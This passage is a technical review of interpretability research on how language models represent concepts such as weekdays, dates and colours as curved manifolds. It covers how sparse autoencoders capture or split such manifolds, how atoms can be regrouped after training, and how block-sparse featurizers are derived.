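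The intervention changes the activation for the day or month named in the prompt. Engels and colleagues reduced these activations to five principal components and fitted a linear map from them to a circle. They then replaced the original day's point with another day's point and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the information to the prompt's last token.

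At layer 8 of Mistral, the plane found earlier with the SAE worked almost as well as one fitted to these prompts. The average gap between the scores of the original and the new answer was −2.01 with the SAE plane and −2.58 with the fitted one, where lower means a stronger push towards the new answer. When each plane was used at layer 6 without refitting, the SAE plane reached −2.32 and the fitted one had almost no effect, at 0.03.

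These results show that the plane contains enough information to set the day, but not that the model calculates with angles. Engels and colleagues also moved the activation to points all over the plane, inside and outside the circle, and found that Mistral's answer depended on the angle. But a model with a separate detector for each day would behave the same way, because at any distance from the centre, the detector with the highest reading would be the one for the day nearest in angle. Later work on circuits found that Llama does not add months on the month circle.

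### The shapes in Llama-3.1-8B

Bhalla and colleagues started from concepts whose values vary smoothly, including age, temperature, the days of the week and colour. For each concept, they wrote a template sentence, filled it with different values and applied PCA to the activations at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. The days formed a cycle, as in earlier work. The colours lay on a paraboloid, a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around the bowl and lightness as another dimension. Bhalla and colleagues also found that nearby points had similar meanings, and that moving an activation between values changed the model's output smoothly.

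They conclude that manifolds are "ubiquitous" in language models, which is hard to reconcile with two interesting groups out of 2,000. But the two methods test different things. The search through SAE groups covers only what the SAE learned and can miss shapes that are split across its atoms. The gallery starts with concepts likely to form smooth shapes, so it can't show how common such shapes are among all the concepts a model represents. The main text also presents the gallery's shapes as plots, without scoring how well each one fits or comparing them with random data.

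Templates make a clean plot more likely. If the sentences differ only in temperature, temperature causes most of the variation in the activations, and PCA will put it in the first components even if it has little influence in ordinary text. The circles in GPT-2 are stronger evidence in this respect, because the activations came from ordinary text.

PCA can also produce a circle when every feature is a single direction. Suppose a network has seven on/off features in perpendicular directions, each shared by two neighbouring days. Monday turns on features 1 and 2, Tuesday turns on 2 and 3, and so on until Sunday turns on 7 and 1. These features fit the strictest version of the linear representation hypothesis. Yet the first two principal components place the seven days evenly around a circle, in the right order, and account for 65 percent of the variance. For an ordered concept with two ends,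 the same construction gives an arch, like the horseshoe of life stages in the previous section.

The irreducibility scores can miss this as well, because Engels and colleagues calculate them on two-dimensional projections. On the circle in this example, a thin band contains at most two days, so the feature looks irreducible. In the full space, the value along each of the seven directions is zero for five of the seven days, so the mixture index is at least 5/7.

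### Comparing candidate shapes

Viewers can easily see the shape they expect in a plot. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva et al., 2026) makes the comparison between expected shape and activations explicit. Its method, SMDS, starts with a candidate shape, expressed as a distance d(yᵢ, yⱼ) between any two values of the concept, and then looks for a linear map W from activations to three dimensions that reproduces those distances.

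For calendar dates, let δ be the difference between two dates as a fraction of the year. The candidate distances include:

| Shape | Distance | 1 January to 1 July | 1 January to 31 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | δ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Semicircle | 2 sin(πδ/2) | 1.41 | 2 |
| Circle | 2 sin(π min(δ, 1 − δ)) | 2 | about 0 |

There are seven candidates in all. The others are logarithmic versions of the line and semicircle, a second kind of circle, and separate clusters at equal distances from each other. The score for each is its stress on activations left out of the fitting:

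S = Σ (‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ²

A stress of 0 means that all the distances match, and mapping every activation to the same point gives a stress of 1.

Tiblias and colleagues wrote short passages about three people and events in their lives, each ending in a question about time. They varied the names, actions and dates, and ran the passages mainly through Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma 2 2B. When the question was who did something first, a circle fitted the dates best in all three models. When the question was who was born in a particular season, separate clusters fitted best. The researchers conclude that models reshape the representation to suit the task.

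The scores for different shapes are often close, so Tiblias and colleagues repeated tenfold cross-validation five times and tested whether the best-scoring shape was significantly better than every alternative. They also added noise to the subspaces the method had found, which reduced the models' accuracy, while equivalent noise in random subspaces had little effect.

Even a shape that fits significantly better than the others may not be the shape of the activations themselves. If a network stored the seven weekdays in seven unrelated directions, a linear map could arrange them in a circle, a line or any other shape, and the arrangement would still hold for new prompts about the same days. Low stress therefore only shows that a linear map can extract the shape. Concepts with hundreds of values, such as calendar dates, are a harder test, especially if the held-out prompts contain dates the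 map was not fitted to.

### Learning the curve from labelled data

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, avoids choosing a shape in advance. Whereas an ordinary linear probe predicts a fixed quantity, such as a song's release year, Modell's Manifold Probe also learns which function of the year to predict. For activations xᵢ with concept values zᵢ, it finds a function f, weights w and an offset b that minimise

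Σ (f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ₁‖w‖² + λ₂ ∫ f″(z)² dz

The first term is the prediction error. The others penalise large weights and functions that bend sharply. The function must have mean zero and variance one, since otherwise f = 0 would be a perfect solution. The probe then looks for the next most predictable function that is uncorrelated with those already found. On the weekday circle, it would find the cosine and sine of the angle and then stop. A further regression finds the direction uₖ that goes with each function fₖ, and the estimated manifold is

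φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

Modell applied the probe to Llama 2 7B, using the titles of 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020 and the names of 17,381 places in the United States. He fitted it to half of each set and tested it on the other half. An earlier study of the same data had found that linear probes could read the year and the coordinates. The new probe found many other functions that could be read from the activations, some of which were encoded more precisely than the year or the coordinates themselves. After a rotation that made the functions easier to interpret, several picked out individual decades or US states. This is evidence that the curve for time occupies several dimensions, as the theories in the previous section predict.

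Testing on held-out titles guards against overfitting, because a function that fits only noise should have an R² of about zero on them. But the derivation also assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the activation, which is unlikely for these data. Musical styles change over the decades and place names reflect local history, so part of the curve for time may represent genre, and part of the surface for space may represent language.

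### Other contexts and other models

All of these shapes come from activations on particular sentences, and context can move those activations considerably. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) measured this effect in 23 base models from six families, with up to 32 billion parameters. They placed each of about 1,000 words in a neutral sentence and in sentences that emphasised, for example, the word's category or the feelings it evokes. They then subtracted the word's activation in the neutral sentence from its activation in each of the others.

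The words moved in many directions, and the first principal component of their movements explained only 7 to 15 percent of the variance. A set of words may therefore be arranged differently in one template than in another, and a single plot can't show whether it is.

But the pattern of movements was similar across models. To compare two models, Hu and colleagues calculated how similarly each pair of words moved within each model, then measured how well these similarities agreed between the two. A model's agreement with the reference model, Qwen2.5-32B, correlated strongly with its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (r = 0.78), and only weakly with its size (r = 0.31, not statistically significant). The similarities in one model also helped predict how held-out words would move in another.

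This is evidence of shared geometry, but not of curves. Hu and colleagues use "manifold" more loosely, to mean the cloud of activations that one word produces in different contexts. They don't claim that these clouds lie on smooth, low-dimensional surfaces.

### Geometry in random data

Some of the reported geometry can be found without training. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park and colleagues (2025) represented categories as the corners of polytopes, shapes such as triangles and tetrahedra, and tested this on more than 900 concepts in Gemma and Llama 3. They also derived a link between concept hierarchies and geometry in which, for example, the direction for "animal" is perpendicular to the direction that distinguishes mammals from other animals.

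In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2024), a LessWrong and ICLR blog post, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the analysis with meaningless categories, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". These categories formed polytopes too. The animal categories still formed polytopes when the team replaced the model's output vectors, one for each token it can produce, with random ones. Words for joy were also roughly perpendicular to sadness, though one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

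This is partly because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. In d dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two of them averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, or about 0.02 when d is 2,048. The original analysis also rescaled the space to have equal variance in every direction, which pushes the vectors further towards right angles. A commenter on the post added that the plot's axes had been calculated from the same words it displayed, so it was hard to see how the result could have been different.

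This criticism doesn't apply to the circles of days and months, because unrelated vectors form a polytope whose corners are all equally far apart, so no order is preferred. The criticism does apply to the clusters that Tiblias and colleagues found for seasons, since four unrelated directions would also give four equally distant clusters. A comparison with random data would be useful there.

The studies vary widely in what they compared their results with:

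| Study | Evidence for the geometry | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Engels and colleagues | PCA plots, irreducibility scores, interventions | Other SAE groups; replacing the whole activation or its average |
| Bhalla and colleagues | PCA plots, interventions | No null baseline in the main text |
| Tiblias and colleagues | Stress on held-out data | Six rival shapes; noise in random subspaces |
| Modell | R² on held-out data | Predicting the average |
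| Hu and colleagues | Agreement between models | 200 random permutations |

Only Hu and colleagues built a permutation test into their main measure, counting agreement between two models only where it exceeded a threshold set by the shuffled data. The same approach would suit the shapes of single concepts. Shuffling the labels would show how often a method finds a circle by chance, and repeating the analysis on an untrained network would show how much of a curve comes from the wording of the prompts, for example from numbers that share digits.

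### Does a circle contradict the linear representation hypothesis?

Bhalla and colleagues place these shapes outside the hypothesis, which they define as one direction per concept. Under that definition, an irreducible circle is a counterexample. They also argue that distances between points on a manifold are meaningful, while the hypothesis is mainly about directions.

Engels and colleagues reject the same claim but keep the idea that features add up. In their revised version of superposition, an activation is

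x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …

where each fᵢ is a point with a few coordinates and each matrix Vᵢ places it in its own subspace, nearly perpendicular to the others. In a footnote, they agree that their circles are linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional flat subspace. Modell considers manifolds compatible with the hypothesis, and Tiblias and colleagues describe them as part of it.

Olah's version of linearity, in his note for Anthropic, rules out some manifold shapes. If features grow stronger by scaling, the whole manifold has to shrink to a single point as the concept fades, so different values of the concept must lie at different angles from that point. For example, a weak signal for 20 degrees would be indistinguishable from a strong signal for 10 if temperatures lay along one ray from the point, but not if they lay on an arc around it.

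The circles in GPT-2 appear to meet this requirement. Their first principal component measures intensity, which changes the radius of the circle, so the points form something like a cone. But an SAE reconstructed the activations in these plots, and its coefficients are never negative. If a single atom represents a day, its outputs lie on a ray regardless of how the original activations were arranged. The template plots from Llama-3.1-8B can't settle the question either, because the prompts changed the concept's value but not its strength.

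Engels and colleagues tried a version of Olah's "midnight on Tuesday" test, with phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". At layer 30 of Mistral, the early phrases lay closer to the previous day and the late ones closer to the next. The seven overlapping features described above could produce the same result if "very late on Monday" weakened the feature shared with Sunday and strengthened the one shared with Tuesday. Olah thinks any multidimensional feature can probably be described as a set of one-dimensional ones. If so, choosing between the descriptions depends on how later layers use the activation, which the shape alone does not determine.

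## How sparse autoencoders represent a manifold

An SAE can accurately reconstruct a curve from straight directions, called atoms, if it uses enough of them. How we interpret the atoms depends on whether a few serve as coordinates for the whole curve or many each cover a small part of it.

### Activations as sums of points on manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues define these possibilities within a model they call the additive mixture of manifolds. Suppose a network has manifolds M₁, M₂, … and any one activation involves only a small set S of them. Then

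x = Σ fᵢ(pᵢ), summed over the i in S

where pᵢ is a point on Mᵢ and the function fᵢ places it in activation space. For a sentence about a cold Tuesday, one term would be a point on the weekday circle and another a point on the temperature curve. If every manifold is a ray, each term is a coefficient times a fixed direction, and the formula becomes the sum z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … of the linear representation hypothesis. If the span dimensions of the manifolds add up to more than the dimension of the activation space, their subspaces have to overlap, which is superposition again. Bhalla and colleagues use the model because it allows exact definitions, and don't claim that real networks satisfy it.

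The sum matters because older methods for finding manifolds usually assign each data point to just one manifold. Dictionaries of landmarks, fixed points that the featurizer blends with weights adding up to 1, also suit a sum poorly because each landmark must represent a whole combination. Covering seven days and ten temperatures would take 70 landmarks, while a sum needs only 17 separate terms.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

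An SAE captures a manifold of span dimension k if one fixed set of at most k atoms reconstructs every point on it to within a small error. For example, we can shift the weekday circle one unit along a third axis, so that it spans three dimensions. Three atoms pointing at the corners of a triangle around the circle then capture it. Before we scale the atoms to length 1, their coefficients for a day at angle θ are (1 + cos(θ − φ))/3, where φ is 0°, 120° or 240° depending on the atom. Monday's coefficients are 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17, and Wednesday's are 0.26, 0.65 and 0.09. All three atoms fire for every day, and none of them corresponds to a particular day.

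The alternative is tiling, in which different atoms cover different parts of the manifold. Bhalla and colleagues compare it to hippocampal cells that each fire when an animal is in one area of its surroundings. They distinguish two forms. In shattering, the parts barely overlap, as when seven atoms each point at a different day of the week and only one fires at a time. In dilution, several atoms fire at each point, and the active set changes gradually along the manifold.

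| Regime | Atoms for the whole manifold | Atoms firing at one point | Which atoms fire together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | At most k | All of them | Every pair |
| Shattering | Many more than k | One or very few | Almost none |
| Dilution | Many more than k | Several | Those covering the same region |

The definition of capture is too strict for some shapes. Even an SAE that uses as few atoms as possible would fail it on a circle centred on the origin. Most SAEs allow only non-negative coefficients, so two atoms can reach only the points in the wedge between them, which covers less than half of the circle. Covering the whole circle takes at least three atoms, although its span dimension is two. The SAE could use its constant vector b to shift the circle so that two atoms are enough, but both atoms would then have to fire on activations that have nothing to do with weekdays.

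Bhalla and colleagues studied these regimes under controlled conditions by training top-k SAEs on artificial activations, each the sum of points from four of 48 known manifolds. As they allowed more atoms to fire, the SAEs went from shattering to capture to dilution. The capture score was highest with about four active atoms in total. That is too few to fully capture four manifolds, which would take around ten atoms because most of the manifolds span two or three dimensions.

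### A theorem about capture

Bhalla and colleagues also prove that capture follows from three conditions:

- The dictionary contains k atoms that together span exactly the manifold's k-dimensional subspace.
- No two atoms in the dictionary are too similar. The cosine of the angle between them, ignoring its sign, must be below 1/(2k − 1).
- The SAE's reconstruction error on the manifold is at most some small number λ.

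An idealised decoder using this dictionary then captures the manifold with an error proportional to λ. For a plain circle, k is 2, so the cosine between any two atoms must be below 1/3, which means they are at least 70.5 degrees apart.

A plane has no room for three atoms that satisfy the similarity condition, so the theorem excludes tiling of a circle. The condition also excludes pairs of opposite atoms, which a ReLU SAE could use to reach both ends of an axis. The idealised decoder doesn't need such pairs because it uses orthogonal matching pursuit, which picks atoms one at a time to fit what remains and allows negative coefficients. A trained SAE instead computes its whole code in a single pass. The theorem shows that a suitable dictionary is enough for capture, but not whether training would produce one.

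### What SAEs do on Llama-3.1-8B

To find out, Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using activations from 500 million tokens of The Pile, a public collection of text. They used five architectures. Besides TopK SAEs and standard ones, whose penalty on the coefficients is known as an L1 penalty, there were three others:

- JumpReLU sets a coefficient to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold.
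- BatchTopK fixes the average number of active atoms over a batch of activations.
- Matryoshka trains nested groups of atoms, so that the smaller groups also have to reconstruct the activations on their own.

The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 atoms, which is 8 or 16 times the number of dimensions in the layer. All SAEs except the standard ones had 64, 128 or 256 atoms active at a time. The analysis covers only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance, as 16 of the 25 listed in the paper did.

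For each known manifold, such as the colours or the days, Bhalla and colleagues built up a set of atoms one by one, each time adding the atom that explained the most remaining variance. After each addition, they measured how well the set reconstructed the manifold. Under capture, this score would level off once the number of atoms matched the dimension of the manifold's span. Averaged over manifolds and architectures, the score kept rising well past that point before levelling off. They conclude that the SAEs are in the dilution regime.

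This is good evidence against compact capture, although the comparison with the span dimension is only approximate. Non-negative coefficients can double the number of atoms needed, so a plateau at twice the span dimension could still reflect a very economical code. The span dimension of a real manifold is also an estimate. If the curve has the ripples that the theory of word counts predicts, each extra atom may capture a real dimension of the curve.

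The atoms' individual responses make the division easier to see. Bhalla and colleagues plotted the responses of each SAE's ten most active atoms against the year in prompts such as "The date is 1987", producing what neuroscientists call tuning curves. Most of the SAEs had atoms for the last digit, which fired every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. Their responses rose and fell smoothly and overlapped. The last-digit atoms may partly reflect tokenization. Llama 3 splits "1987" into "198" and "7", and the activations came from the last token, so an atom that detects "7" would produce the same pattern.

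The team sampled points in the space around the days manifold and coloured each by its most active atom. Different atoms were most active for different days. The shape of the coloured regions depended on the architecture, with TopK SAEs dividing the space by angle and standard SAEs using straight boundaries. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, Goodfire's post about the same work, describes an atom labelled "Cold weather and its effects" that fires at one end of the temperature curve and another about extreme heat that fires at the other end.

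### Labels that missed a rhyme

A person who read the two temperature labels together could guess what they have in common. Guessing would be harder for a manifold Goodfire found in a language model, which orders words by how closely they rhyme with "-ore". Perfect rhymes such as "door" are at one end, near-rhymes such as "car" are in between, and poor rhymes such as "wire" are at the other end.

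Goodfire lists 23 SAE atoms that rebuild this shape, each with an automatically generated label. None of the labels mentions rhyme or sound endings. They include words beginning with "Hor", the word "correlation", legal party names such as "Petitioner", boundaries between XML tags, and descriptions of triangles. Goodfire describes the atoms as apparently unrelated, which is a little too strong, because 17 of the 23 labels name a word or fragment containing the letters "or". Someone reading the whole list would probably suspect a spelling pattern, but would still have to know which 23 of the many thousands of atoms to read together.

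The labelling may also have caused some of the failure, because the system described one atom at a time. A labeller shown the whole group, or examples from all along the curve, might have noticed the rhyme.

### Why training splits a manifold

The penalty on coefficients favors tiling. Suppose an SAE must perfectly reconstruct points on a circle of radius 1. With four evenly spaced atoms, the coefficients add up to 1.27 on average. With eight atoms the average falls to 1.05, and with 24 it is 1.006. The minimum is 1, which the SAE reaches when an atom points exactly at the target. Adding atoms therefore keeps lowering the loss, by smaller and smaller amounts, even though the reconstruction is already perfect.

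*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) formalizes this in two results and uses them to motivate a featurizer whose units are subspaces. Dalili and Mahdavi work at Pennsylvania State University, so the analysis comes from outside Goodfire.

Their geometric result gives the minimum number of atoms, N, that an SAE needs for a feature filling a sphere of radius t in a d-dimensional subspace. If at most k atoms may fire for the feature at once, k is less than d, and the error may not exceed ε, then

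N ≥ C(t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

where C depends on d and k but not on the error. Suppose the error may be a tenth of the radius and only one atom fires at a time. Leaving C aside, the bound grows from 10 for two dimensions to 100 for three and 100,000 for six. If three atoms may fire for the six-dimensional feature, it drops to 10. If six may fire, six atoms rebuild the feature perfectly and there is no need to split it.

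The exponential growth also depends on the feature filling its sphere. Dalili and Mahdavi call d the intrinsic dimension, but it is the dimension of the subspace that the feature spans. A curve that winds through six dimensions is still one-dimensional, and the number of tiles it needs grows with its length. The bound is therefore far too pessimistic for concepts such as years or temperatures.

Their other result concerns training with an L1 penalty when the SAE already has a perfect set of perpendicular atoms for a feature, plus one unused atom. The penalty shrinks each active coefficient by λ, which leaves an error of λ along each of the d axes and a total error of λ√d. An atom pointing straight at the activation would leave an error of only λ.

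For a point halfway between two axes, at distance 1 from the origin, with λ = 0.1, two atoms along the axes get coefficients of 0.607 each. The loss, which is half the squared error plus the penalty, is 0.131. A single atom along the diagonal gets a coefficient of 0.9 and lowers the loss to 0.095. If a third atom starts at right angles to the plane of the first two and turns towards the diagonal, it stays inactive for the first 45 degrees and the loss doesn't change. After that it starts to fire, and the loss falls.

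The set of perpendicular atoms is therefore not a minimum, because a continuous path leads from it to a lower loss. Dalili and Mahdavi also sketch an argument that repeating this step drives a trained SAE all the way to the exponential regime. However, gradient descent has no gradient to follow where the loss is flat, and the proof assumes that every activation gets the best possible code, which a real encoder may not find. The proof is also for SAEs with an L1 penalty, but TopK SAEs, which have no such penalty, dilute manifolds too. Limiting the number of active atoms may have a similar effect, since an atom saved on one manifold can be used for another.

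Dalili and Mahdavi measured modest splitting in real SAEs. They clustered similar atoms and divided the size of each cluster by the number of principal components needed to explain 80 percent of its variance. The median ratio was 1.67 for Mistral 7B and 2.18 for GPT-2. Because of the 80 percent cut-off, a large cluster of perpendicular atoms would score about 1.25. The measured clusters therefore have some redundant atoms, but far fewer than exponential growth would produce.

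### Does tiling use up the dictionary?

If SAEs keep adding atoms to common manifolds, they may have none left for rare features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025), another Goodfire study, calculates when this would happen. It models training as dividing N atoms among features to minimise the total loss. The i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^(−(1 + α)), and its loss when given n atoms is proportional to n^(−β).

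If every feature is a single direction, each needs only one atom, and an SAE with N atoms learns the N most common features. With manifolds, the number of features learned still grows in proportion to N if β is larger than α. If β is smaller, the number grows only as N^((1 + β)/(1 + α)), so the ratio of learned features to atoms shrinks towards zero as N increases. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, an SAE with ten times as many atoms learns only five times as many features. A single manifold can be enough to cause this slowdown. In a simulation where the most common feature was a manifold with β far below α and all the others were single directions, an SAE with 100 million atoms learned just 3 million features.

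Nobody knows the real values of α and β. The researchers measured a β of about 0.05 for hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions. To estimate α, they plotted how often each atom fires against its rank in Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. The slopes were −0.57 and −0.74, which they read as an α between about 0.5 and 0.7. But their formula gives a slope of −(1 + α), so α would be negative and these SAEs would be in the harmless regime. The researchers also warn that the firing rates of atoms may not match those of the underlying features.

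Michaud and colleagues tested how varying a feature's strength, meaning its distance from the origin, affects the number of atoms an SAE uses to represent it. When all the points lay at the same distance, adding atoms kept reducing the loss, in some cases past 10,000 atoms. When the distance varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about 2d atoms for a feature spanning d dimensions. The SAEs had apparently learned a set of axes, with one atom for each direction along each axis. Since real features probably vary in strength, Michaud and colleagues consider this result the best reason to doubt that manifolds use up the dictionary.

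This seems to contradict the path of falling loss, because an atom that points straight at the activation gives a lower loss at any distance. The encoder may explain the difference. It compares a weighted sum with a fixed threshold, and the sum grows with distance. If an atom fires at points within 45 degrees of its direction at distance 1, it fires within 69 degrees at distance 2 and never fires at distance 0.5. One pass through a ReLU encoder therefore can't keep the tiles the same size as the distance varies. Michaud and colleagues found the same plateau for JumpReLU, which also uses fixed thresholds. A TopK encoder ranks the atoms instead, and the ranking can stay the same at every distance, so it might keep tiling, which would be worth testing.

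Michaud and colleagues also checked whether real SAEs have many atoms crowded together. In Gemma Scope, few atoms had a near-duplicate. In some of the SAEs, between 10 and 100 atoms had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour, and in the one they examined closely, those neighbours never fired in over 250 million tokens. SAEs trained on the image model InceptionV1 had more near-duplicates, though some could be accidental copies, which the L1 penalty does little to prevent. The test would detect only very fine tiling, since even seven atoms pointing at the seven weekdays have a cosine similarity of 0.62 with their neighbours, well below the threshold.

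These results suggest that sparse autoencoders split a manifold among a moderate number of atoms. The groups that Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2 had nine atoms for the days, 16 for the months and 10 for the years. Someone who reads the atoms one at a time could miss a circle split this way, even though each group uses only a tiny part of the dictionary.

### Do manifolds explain unstable atoms and brittle steering?

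Bhalla and colleagues argue that manifolds also explain some well-known failures of SAEs. For example, SAEs trained separately on the same activations often learn different atoms. On a continuous circle, eight evenly spaced atoms work equally well after any rotation, so two runs could learn different sets.

The evidence for this comes from comparing SAEs with different architectures. Their atom directions and their codes for random text matched poorly, but their codes for points on a single manifold agreed strongly. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because any SAE that reconstructs a manifold accurately has to preserve the differences between its points, so accurate SAEs will produce similar codes. The comparison also varied the architecture, while the claim is about repeated runs.

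Atoms could be unstable across training runs even if every feature were a single direction. In the model of Michaud and colleagues, an SAE learns the most common features until it runs out of atoms. Features near the cut-off are almost equally common, so small differences between runs could decide which ones it learns. Absorption, a documented problem, may also contribute. For example, an atom for words beginning with S may fail to fire on one particular word because a more specific atom fires instead, and these exceptions could differ from run to run. Researchers could separate these explanations by training the same SAE from several random starting points and checking whether the atoms that fail to match across runs lie mostly on known manifolds.

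The plain weekday circle illustrates the manifold account of brittle steering. If we start at Monday and add twice the Wednesday direction, we reach a point about twice the circle's radius from the center and 74 degrees from Monday, which is closer to Tuesday than to Wednesday. The network may respond unpredictably if activations so far from the circle never occurred during training.

But single atoms could also steer badly because an atom useful for reconstruction may have little effect on the output. Dalili and Mahdavi note that steering vectors made without SAEs have reliability problems too. Bhalla and colleagues steered by moving activations between averages of real ones. They did not compare this with pushing along single atoms, so their experiment can't show how much of the brittleness comes from leaving the manifold. They say in their main text that geometry "explains" these limitations,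 but in an appendix they say only that it can partially explain many of them, which fits the evidence better.

### Grouping atoms after training

If an existing SAE has split a manifold among several atoms, it may be possible to identify those atoms and regroup them. Engels and colleagues did this by grouping atoms that point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues argue against relying on direction, because atoms that capture a manifold may be perpendicular to each other, and atoms that tile it may point in very different directions. For example, on the weekday circle, atoms for days two or three apart have negative cosine similarities.

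They use firing patterns instead. For each activation, let sᵢ be 1 if atom i fires and −1 if it doesn't. They fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets and neuroscientists later applied to groups of neurons:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The first sum covers every pair of atoms. The number hᵢ accounts for how often atom i fires overall, and the coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly atoms i and j are directly linked, controlling for all the other atoms. If two atoms often fire together only because both tend to fire with a third, their coupling should be close to zero.

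Couplings are positive when a few atoms capture a manifold together, because those atoms fire together, and negative when seven atoms each detect a different day, because those atoms rarely do. Grouping only atoms that fire together would miss the seven days, so the method groups atoms by the size of their couplings, regardless of sign. It then applies PCA to each group's codes and keeps the groups in which a few components explain most of the variation.

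Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of grouping atoms, using nine atoms chosen with the help of labels, three each for colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings separated the three concepts clearly, while the similarity of the atoms' directions and the correlation between their coefficients did not. A simpler measure, how often one atom fires given that another does, worked about as well as the Ising model. This was a small test, however, and Engels and colleagues did find the days and months by comparing directions. Grouping by direction can work when atoms covering neighbouring parts of the manifold have directions similar enough to link them in a chain.

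The full method, run without labels on a BatchTopK SAE for Llama-3.1-8B, recovered separate groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a manifold the researchers had not been looking for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. These examples were selected, so we can't infer from them how often a group is meaningful.

Bhalla and colleagues call grouping atoms after training "a workaround, not a solution". Many atoms respond to parts of several concepts, which blurs the couplings, and the groups can be only as good as the SAE's division of the manifold. Grouping is hardest under dilution, the regime in which they found the SAEs, because the mixture of positive and negative couplings doesn't form clear groups. Rare atoms are also hard to group. Two unrelated atoms that each fire on one token in a thousand would fire together by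 chance only once in a million tokens, so telling whether they avoid each other takes a lot of text. Goodfire doesn't consider this method the most efficient either, and says it is developing architectures designed to find manifolds directly.

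## How block-sparse featurizers work

A block-sparse featurizer (BSF) groups its directions before training, so researchers don't have to group them afterwards. Each group, or block, has a few directions, often two to four, and switches on or off as a whole. The BSF rebuilds an activation from a few blocks, and the directions within an active block can combine freely.

### The assumption built into an encoder

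The case for blocks starts from a claim in *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) that every SAE design assumes something about how concepts are arranged in activation space, and that an SAE misses concepts arranged differently. The assumption comes from the encoder, which usually works in two steps. It multiplies the activation by a matrix of weights to get a preliminary code, then replaces that code with the nearest one in an allowed set. For a ReLU, the allowed set contains every code without negative numbers, so (0.8, −0.3, 0.5) becomes (0.8, 0, 0.5). If only one coefficient may be nonzero, the same code becomes (0.8, 0, 0).

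The allowed set limits where an atom can fire. With a ReLU or JumpReLU, an atom fires everywhere on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. A top-k encoder ranks the atoms against each other, which lets it separate concepts by angle, but it uses the same number of atoms for every activation, however many dimensions the concept needs.

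Hindupur and colleagues tested these limits on artificial clusters of points, with each cluster standing for a concept. The best ReLU and JumpReLU atoms detected a cluster perfectly (an F1 score of 1) when a flat boundary could isolate it, but scored at most 0.5 when no flat boundary could. In another test, the clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions, and a top-k SAE explained 80 percent of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension.

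SpaDE, designed by Hindupur and colleagues, measures distances to learned landmarks instead of taking weighted sums. It detected both kinds of cluster perfectly, but the tests used only concepts that exclude each other. Its coefficients always add up to 1, so like other landmark dictionaries, it is a poor fit for an activation that combines several concepts. Hindupur and colleagues recommend working out how a network arranges its concepts and designing the encoder to match, and they don't claim that SpaDE is best in general.

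### Deriving block sparsity

Fel and colleagues follow this advice, taking the additive mixture of manifolds as their description of the activations. They add the assumption that each manifold lies in a flat subspace of b dimensions, where b is much smaller than the number of neurons. Let the rows of the matrix Dᵢ be b perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the i-th subspace. A point on the manifold is then zᵢDᵢ, where zᵢ is a list of b coordinates, and the activation is

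x = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … + noise

Most of the lists are zero. All the lists together form the code z, and the task is to find the most probable z given x and the matrices. This requires a prior, which is how likely each code is before seeing the activation. Fel and colleagues assume that each block is on with probability p, independently of the others. When a block is on, its coordinates are equally likely to be anywhere in a ball of radius R.

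By Bayes' rule, the most probable code maximises the prior probability of the code times the probability of x given the code. Taking the negative logarithm turns this product into a sum to be minimised. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², the part that depends on x becomes ‖x − x̂‖²/2σ², where x̂ is the reconstruction. In the prior, each block that is off contributes −log(1 − p). Each block that is on contributes −log(p/V), where V is the volume of the ball, because the probability p is spread evenly over that volume. Switching on one more block therefore always adds the same amount, log((1 − p)V/p). After multiplying everything by σ² and dropping constants, the problem is to minimise

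½‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active blocks), with λ = σ² log((1 − p)V/p)

Suppose each block has two dimensions and is on 10 percent of the time, the ball has radius 2, and σ is 0.1. Then V is about 12.6 and λ is about 0.047. If the blocks are also perpendicular to each other, switching one on lowers the error term by half the block's squared length, so it is worth doing when that length exceeds √(2λ), or about 0.31.

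The penalty depends on the number of active blocks, not on where each point lies in its ball. An SAE's penalty applies to every coefficient, which is why it favors tiling. Other priors change the penalty. A Gaussian prior on an active block's coordinates adds a penalty on their squared size. A prior whose probability falls off exponentially with distance from the centre makes the penalty proportional to that distance.

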